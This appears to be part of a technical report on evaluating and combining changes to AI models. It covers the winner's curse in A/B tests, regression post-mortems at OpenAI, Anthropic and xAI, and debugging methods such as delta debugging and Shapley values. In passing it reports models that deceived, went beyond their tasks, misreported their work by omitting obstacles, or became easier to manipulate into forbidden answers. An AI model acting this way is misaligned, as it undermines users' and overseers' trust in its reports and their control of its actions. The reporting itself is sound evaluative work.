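Companies that use holdbacks often find that the combined gain is smaller than the sum of the gains they measured separately. Spotify warns that ten features that each improved a metric by 1% do not guarantee a 10% gain, partly because features interact or compete. The combined gain can also fall short when features don't interact, because of how companies choose what to ship.

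Every measured effect is the true effect plus some luck. A company that ships only the changes with good results ships a disproportionate number of lucky ones, so their measured gains are too high on average, a bias called the *winner's curse*. *Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018) studies this bias in large programmes of A/B tests. According to *MUSE* (2025), the paper examines how adding up only the significant results inflates the estimated total, and proposes estimators that correct for this inflation.

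Suppose a company tests 100 changes that each truly raise a metric by 1 point. The tests have a standard error of 1 point, and the company ships changes whose measured gain is at least 1.96 standard errors, or 1.96 points. About 17 will pass, with an average measured gain of 2.5 points. Adding up the measured gains gives 42 points, but the true gain is 17. Four times as many users in each test would halve the standard error, which would lower the threshold to 0.98 points. About half the changes would then pass, with an average measured gain of 1.4 points, much closer to the true 1 point.

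Running more tests of the same size does not remove the bias. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), it persists even with infinitely many experiments if each has a limited sample, and it is worse when the effects are small compared with the noise.

The same bias makes harms look smaller than they are. Suppose many changes each add 1.2 points of flattery, the standard error is 0.7, and a change passes if its measured increase is below 1 point. About 39% will pass, with an average measured increase of only 0.5. A developer who ships three of these together would expect an increase of 1.5 points but get 3.6, even if the changes don't interact.

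Retesting the winning changes on fresh prompts corrects for luck in the choice of prompts, but not for luck in the training run. If the developer releases the same model it tested, users still benefit from a lucky run. If it trains a new model that combines the winning changes, that luck doesn't carry over, and some of the gain disappears. Model changes are therefore more exposed to the winner's curse than website features, which work the same way after launch as during the test.

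When a bundle gains less than expected, luck in the original tests may explain more of the shortfall than interactions do. GrowthBook cites figures from Airbnb, where the simple sum of the gains was twice the result of a holdback. After a correction for selection, the total was still 1.3 times the holdback's result. The correction removed about 70% of the excess, and the other 30% could come from interactions, effects that faded with time and faults in the correction itself. Eppo, another vendor of testing software, also concludes in *A/B Testing* that interactions are rarely the main reason for a large gap. Both companies are talking about product features, so the share due to interactions could be larger for training changes. A developer should still retest the separate changes before blaming a disappointing bundle on interactions.

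### OpenAI's promises and what followed

In its May 2025 post-mortem, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, sometimes run an "alpha" phase with volunteers, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

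The last of these is the best documented. OpenAI published a safety report with its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 and another, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), with an update in October. The October report has sections on mental health, hallucinations and deception. In April 2025, an update of this kind came with only brief release notes.

OpenAI appears to have begun testing for sycophancy soon after the rollback, since it reported significant advances in minimising it in the GPT-5 system card. It is less clear how prominent these tests are now. The GPT-6 Astra card has sections on hallucinations, deception and agents that ignore restrictions, but none with sycophancy in its title. OpenAI may still test for it without giving it a separate section.

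There is also good evidence that a model's behaviour can now block a launch. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI gave up a good deal by cancelling the model, which was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

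Other models were released with regressions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after finding that it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the system card, the two models, released in November, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Before release, OpenAI also found that both models had become easier to manipulate into answering forbidden requests. It adjusted when they refuse, but Mowshowitz notes that this only partly solved the problem.

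A company can reasonably accept one regression and reject another, and GPT-6.1 may have been far worse than GPT-6.2. But outsiders can check this only if the company publishes its margins along with its results. Jackson credits OpenAI for the cancellation but objects to a private company making such decisions at all.

The cancellation also did not test OpenAI's most demanding promise, which is to stop a launch when testers dislike a model that scores well. GPT-6.1 failed measured evaluations, whereas HH passed them and worried only the people who talked to it. OpenAI has announced no launch that it stopped because of testers' concerns about a model with good scores.

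### Releasing changes separately or together

A developer could avoid many of these difficulties by releasing one change at a time. If behaviour gets worse after a release, the latest change is the likely cause, and the developer can withdraw it without losing the others. Each release also tests the new change together with those already shipped, which is a combination people will use.

Separate releases identify which change triggered a regression, but another change may be just as responsible. In case 2 of the first table in this report, A and B each helped alone but did harm together. Whichever ships first raises the score, and the other then lowers it and looks harmful. Removing the change that shipped second will still fix the regression.

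Separate releases also take longer and cost more. Five training changes released one at a time require five full-size models, each with its own tests and rollout. At three weeks each, the last would arrive after 15 weeks. A developer who screens the five changes on small models and then bundles them needs only one full-size model, though also training a full-size model for each change would remove the saving. A developer who tests changes separately can also reject ones that work only in combination, such as the skills channel, which made an agent worse by itself but better alongside the facts channel.

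In its post-mortem, OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", but it did not promise to stop bundling changes. No published experiment compares bundling changes with shipping them separately for language models, so the choice depends mostly on how much work each change takes to test and undo. Edits to the system prompt or memory can ship separately with little extra work, because the developer can switch them off within hours. Narrow training changes can share a bundle. A new reward signal based on users' approval is worth a full-size run and its own release, since it can affect every reply and the A/B test is likely to favour it whether or not it does harm.

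## Finding the responsible change after a regression

For about six weeks in March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its work had gotten worse. In a post-mortem on 23 April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around its models, none of which altered a model's weights.

| Change | Live in 2026 | Models affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
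| Lower default reasoning effort (medium instead of high) | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Restored a higher default |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Corrected the bug |
| System prompt instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Removed the instruction |

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort had been slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Users turned out to prefer the slower, more capable setting.

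Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model can refer back to why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. A bug instead cleared it on every later turn of the session. This made Claude forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic believes it also used up customers' usage limits faster than expected.

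The changes affected different people at different times. The lower effort affected anyone who kept the default, while the bug affected only people who returned to an idle session. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the program and which features they relied on. Together, the complaints looked like one broad but inconsistent decline. At first Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

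Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One was an internal test of how the server queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing external builds. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but Willison had 11 of them open when he read the post-mortem and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

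### What interacted and what only overlapped

The lower effort and the bug were both live from 26 March to 7 April. Some users had both, and Anthropic has not reported whether each made the other worse. The instruction to write less came six days after the bug fix, so it could have combined with either of the other two changes only for people still running an old version.

A system prompt instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final responses, unless a task needed more detail. It passed weeks of tests, but Anthropic says it hurt coding when combined with other prompt changes. Staff found the 3% drop in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by removing lines from the system prompt and running a broader set of evaluations.

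This ablation left the rest of the prompt in place. To establish an interaction, Anthropic would also need to know the instruction's effect on the same evaluation without the other prompt changes. The company has not published that result or named the other changes. The earlier tests used a narrower set of evaluations, so they may have missed a harm that the instruction caused on its own, and the published results fit that explanation as well as they fit an interaction.

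The evidence is better for an interaction between the bug and the display change. If the bug alone spoiled 20% of resumed sessions, the display change alone spoiled none, and the two together spoiled none, the interaction term I would be −20 percentage points. The interaction misled the investigators because it reduced the bug's harm.

Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public build and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every edit to the system prompt. It also promised to keep testing the effect of individual lines of the prompt, and to restrict instructions written for one model to that model. Changes that might make Claude less capable will, it said, have longer trial periods and gradual rollouts.

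The broader evaluations address the clearest failure, since one of them detected the damage from the instruction. Using the public build may help less, because Anthropic missed the bug in external builds too. Staff would also have to use the program as customers do, including leaving sessions idle. Removing one line at a time can miss a harm that either of two lines is enough to cause, because the other still causes it. Testing the removal of every pair would take far longer, since a 40-line prompt contains 780 pairs.

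### Reproducing the failure

To search for the cause, a developer needs a test that the new update fails and the previous version passes. It can build one from conversations that users included in their complaints, with the users' consent, and keep the prompts, settings and scoring method fixed. If the previous version also fails, the harm predates the update, and the search has to include earlier releases.

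Language models' answers vary, so one response is not enough to judge a version. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that after a failure, developers may be unable to tell whether the cause is a genuine defect, a sampling artefact, the environment or an interaction among them. A version that gives bad answers 9% of the time will pass a single trial 91% of the time. If a developer instead samples 400 responses and rejects any version with more than 5% bad answers, the test will wrongly pass this version, or wrongly reject one with a true rate of 3%, at most about 1% of the time. Smaller differences need far more data, and detecting a fall in the rate of bad answers from 10% to 9% with an 80% chance of success takes about 13,500 responses from each version.

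The test may also be faulty. *MedForge-RSI* (Chen and Feng, 2026) describes a detector of faked medical images that repeatedly proposed changes to its own notes and tools. Each change had to pass a test before the system adopted it. A five-character error in the scoring code made every comparison a tie, so every change passed. Final accuracy was 69.5%, compared with 87.0% in a later run of the same configuration with a working test.

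Chen and Feng attribute the whole difference to the faulty test, but two other runs with a working test reached only 76.5% and 74.5%. Ordinary variation could therefore explain much of the difference. Still, a developer can catch this kind of error with little effort by checking that the test fails a version known to be bad.

### Rolling back all or part of an update

If a regression is still causing harm, the developer should roll back before finding the cause, and save the failing build for the investigation. When the chatbot Grok began posting antisemitic messages in July 2025, its developer, xAI, disabled it about 16 hours after the update that caused the posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that a code change had brought back outdated instructions. Using ablations and other experiments, xAI traced the behavior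 to three lines of the instructions, including one that told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI did not say whether any one of these lines would have caused the behavior alone.

A full rollback, like OpenAI's of GPT-4o, returns users to a combination that the developer has already released, while a partial rollback creates another untested combination. If Anthropic had withdrawn only the display change, for example, the bug would have appeared in sessions where that change had been hiding it. Developers should therefore run the whole release suite on a partly rolled-back version, not just the test for the harm they are trying to fix.

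Developers can undo a system prompt edit or switch off memory within hours, though stored notes will affect replies again if memory is switched back on. If the update merged several specialist models, developers can repeat the merge without one of them. Reward signals and training data are harder to remove because developers have to restore older weights or train new ones.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the difficulty of finding the cause of a harmless habit. Its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

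Investigators then compared responses that used the creature words with responses to the same training tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with creature words higher. This check required no new training run, but it did not show how much of the increase the signal had caused.

OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of the creatures also rose without that prompt. Some of the models' own responses had become training data, which could reinforce the pattern. In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added an instruction not to mention them to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent. Removing a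 reward signal may not be enough if the training data still contains responses from models trained with it.

### Bisection and delta debugging

When the developer can easily build versions with different changes, *bisection* is the search that needs the fewest tests. The developer lists the changes, usually in the order staff made them, and tests a version with the first half. If that version fails, one of those changes triggered the failure, so the developer tries fewer of them. If it passes, the developer adds half of the remaining changes. Each test halves the number of candidates, so 16 changes take four tests. The search ends at the change that turned a pass into a failure. If that change is harmful only in combination with an earlier one, bisection won't identify the earlier one.

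*Delta debugging* can find both. Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, developed it for ordinary software, where changes by different programmers can work separately and fail together. The basic procedure has three steps:

1. Divide the changes into two halves and test each half on the old version.
2. If one half fails, divide it again and repeat.
3. If both halves pass, the failure needs changes from each. Search the first half while keeping all of the second, then search the second while keeping all of the first.

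In Zeller's example, a program with eight changes fails only when changes 3 and 6 are both present.

| Test | Changes applied | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | Pass | |
| 2 | 5–8 | Pass | The failure needs both halves |
| 3 | 1, 2, 5–8 | Pass | |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5–8 | Fail | Look at 3 and 4 |
| 5 | 3, 5–8 | Fail | The failure needs 3 |
| 6 | 1–4, 5, 6 | Fail | Look at 5 and 6 |
| 7 | 1–4, 5 | Pass | The failure needs 6 |

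The search takes seven tests, although there are 256 possible combinations. Bisection would have taken three and blamed change 6 alone.

Some combinations of software changes won't run at all. Zeller's extended method records such a test as unresolved and tries smaller groups of changes, which are more likely to run. He used it when a new release of the debugger GDB stopped working with a graphical program that he maintained. The release changed 178,000 lines, which he divided into 8,721 changes. The search took 470 tests and 48 hours. Grouping related changes reduced this to 289 tests and 20 hours. The responsible change had reworded a message from "Arguments" to "Argument list", and the graphical program could not interpret the new wording.

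Zeller's delta debugging method works best if adding changes to a failing version never makes it pass. The display change in Claude Code violated this condition by suppressing the bug. The method will still find a set of changes that causes the failure, but when the failure depends on several changes, the set may include unnecessary ones.

The original method also assumes that one run settles each test. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) adapts it for an elevator system and a mobile robot, whose results vary between runs. The adapted method repeats the runs and compares the results statistically, though its faster versions do this only when necessary. Shortening a failing test often made the failure occur more reliably. If that also happens with language models, cutting a long conversation down to the part that triggers a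 bad answer would reduce the compute needed for every later test.

Delta debugging suits prompts because testing a new combination of changes only requires editing the prompt. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses it to minimise the worked examples in a prompt. For training changes, though, seven tests could require training seven new models. With only three training changes, it is better to complete the factorial design.

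### When no single change looks responsible

Investigators sometimes test every suspected change without finding an adequate explanation. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes OpenAI's investigation of complaints about Codex. The team tested successive versions of the program, recent prompt edits and the web search setting, and concluded that none had caused a regression. It found smaller problems, including weaker results on some older hardware and a bug that affected less than 0.25% of sessions. The team concluded that the cause was a combination of smaller problems and gradual shifts in behaviour, rather than a single large problem.

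The team also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches for parts of the software. Sixty switches can be set in more than a billion billion combinations, so removing them makes any later search much easier. The team's separate tests could not rule out harm from a combination.

Separate tests can be badly misleading. In an invented example, an update contains changes A, B and C, and the developer's limit for bad responses is 5%.

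| Changes present | Bad responses |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Any one | 3% |
| Any two | 9% |
| All three | 10% |

The three changes together raise the rate by eight percentage points, although each adds only one point to the old model and removing any one from the bundle lowers the rate by only one. The other five points come from an interaction between changes. The rate is 2% with no changes, 3% with any one and 9% with any two, so each pair has an interaction of 5 points (9 − 3 − 3 + 2). Neither test includes the step from one change to two, so both give one point, a match that would normally suggest the effects simply accumulate.

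Bisection would identify whichever change came second in the list as the cause. Delta debugging would return a pair, such as B and C, because those two changes alone exceed the limit. But the other two pairs are just as bad. Removing only B would leave A and C, and the rate would still be 9%. The developer would have to remove two of the three changes to get below the limit.

A *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, offers a way to share out the eight points. The developer takes every order in which it could add the changes, notes how much each one adds when its turn comes, and averages the results. For A, this gives

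φ_A = ⅓(Y_A − Y_0) + ⅙(Y_AB − Y_B) + ⅙(Y_AC − Y_C) + ⅓(Y_ABC − Y_BC)

φ_A = ⅓(1) + ⅙(6) + ⅙(6) + ⅓(1) = 2.67 points

B and C also get 2.67 points each, so the three shares add up to 8. A change's share is not how much the rate would fall if the developer removed that change. Removing A lowers the rate by 1 point, not 2.67, and removing B as well lowers it by another 6. A Shapley split cannot distinguish interaction from accumulation, because the shares would also be 2.67 if each change always added 2.67 points regardless of the others.

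If A and B interact, their values each include half of the interaction, even if A contains a mistake and B only exposes it. The values therefore don't establish which change is at fault. The developer still has to decide which change is easier to repair and which is worth keeping.

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, calculated exact Shapley values for the five components of an agent built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by testing all 32 combinations on questions that require several facts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full agent scored 0.163 higher than the bare model. The Shapley values were +0.177 for tool use, +0.028 for structured reasoning, +0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning.

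These averages don't show that a component's effect can be positive in one combination and negative in another. Adding structured reasoning to an agent that only had tools lowered its score by 0.067, but adding it to one with tools, planning and reflection raised the score by 0.094. Liu still concludes that the effects were mostly additive, because a model without interactions explained 92% of the variation between combinations. But tool use alone accounts for about 86% of the variation in Liu's published scores, and agents without tools also lacked the command for submitting an answer. The 92% figure is therefore weak evidence that the other four components combined additively.

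Repeated runs also changed which component looked harmful. In the run with all 32 combinations, removing memory from the full agent raised its score from 0.210 to 0.254, more than removing any other component did. Over ten runs, removing memory lowered the average score slightly, from 0.177 to 0.170. A team that relied on the first run would have removed memory for no benefit. Liu's Shapley values also come from that run, so the small ones could change if it were repeated.

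### Better components and a worse system

The change responsible for a regression may be a genuine improvement. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, use the term *self-defeating improvement* for cases where one model in a system gets better at its own task but another model that uses its output gets worse, even after retraining on the new output. *Optimas* (2025) gives one reason this can happen in systems built from language models: developers may optimise an early component without knowing which outputs work best for the later ones.

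Wu and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a system that uses a pair of cameras to detect cars and pedestrians. One model estimates depth from the images, and separate detectors use its estimates. A different training objective reduced the depth model's error from 1.28 to 1.21. But after retraining, one car detector's average precision, a measure of accuracy, fell from 39.9 to 38.8. The new objective had improved depth estimates for nearby objects but worsened them for distant ones, and most cars were far away.

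More recent evidence that improvements can fail together is often less clear. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) tested additions to systems that look up documents before answering. The best combination achieved only 28% of the sum of the separate gains. However, its components did not exactly match those tested separately, so the shortfall does not measure an interaction.

In one round, Chen and Feng's system adopted seven changes that had each passed the acceptance test. The resulting detector was 94% accurate on genuine images, compared with 60% for the original, but 72% accurate on fakes, compared with 99%. Overall accuracy was 83%, which looked acceptable.

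Chen and Feng responded with a check that rejects a whole batch if accuracy on either kind of image changes markedly. It made no false rejections in 40 rounds. They report no tests of smaller groups, so we can't tell whether the seven changes interacted. The acceptance test allowed each change to lose one correct answer in 100 and measured only total accuracy, so seven small shifts towards calling images genuine could each have passed and then added up.

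Removing an improvement is not always the best repair. In Wu and colleagues' system, the better depth model also harmed pedestrian detection. Both pedestrian detectors lost precision on a bird's-eye-view measure, and one of them also lost precision in three dimensions. The researchers suspected that noisy estimates for distant pedestrians were interfering with training, so they retrained both detectors using only pedestrians within 20 metres, the range of the test. These are the resulting scores for average precision in three dimensions:

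| Detector | Old depth, all pedestrians | New depth, all pedestrians | Old depth, nearby only | New depth, nearby only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 30.5 | 34.2 |
| Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 44.1 | 46.1 |

The new depth model and the narrower training data each lowered Point-RCNN's score when used alone, but together they almost restored it, an interaction of +10.5 points. For Frustum PointNet, the same combination gave the best score, 3.1 points above the original. A team that blamed the new depth model and withdrew it would have protected Point-RCNN but lost most of the gain in Frustum PointNet.
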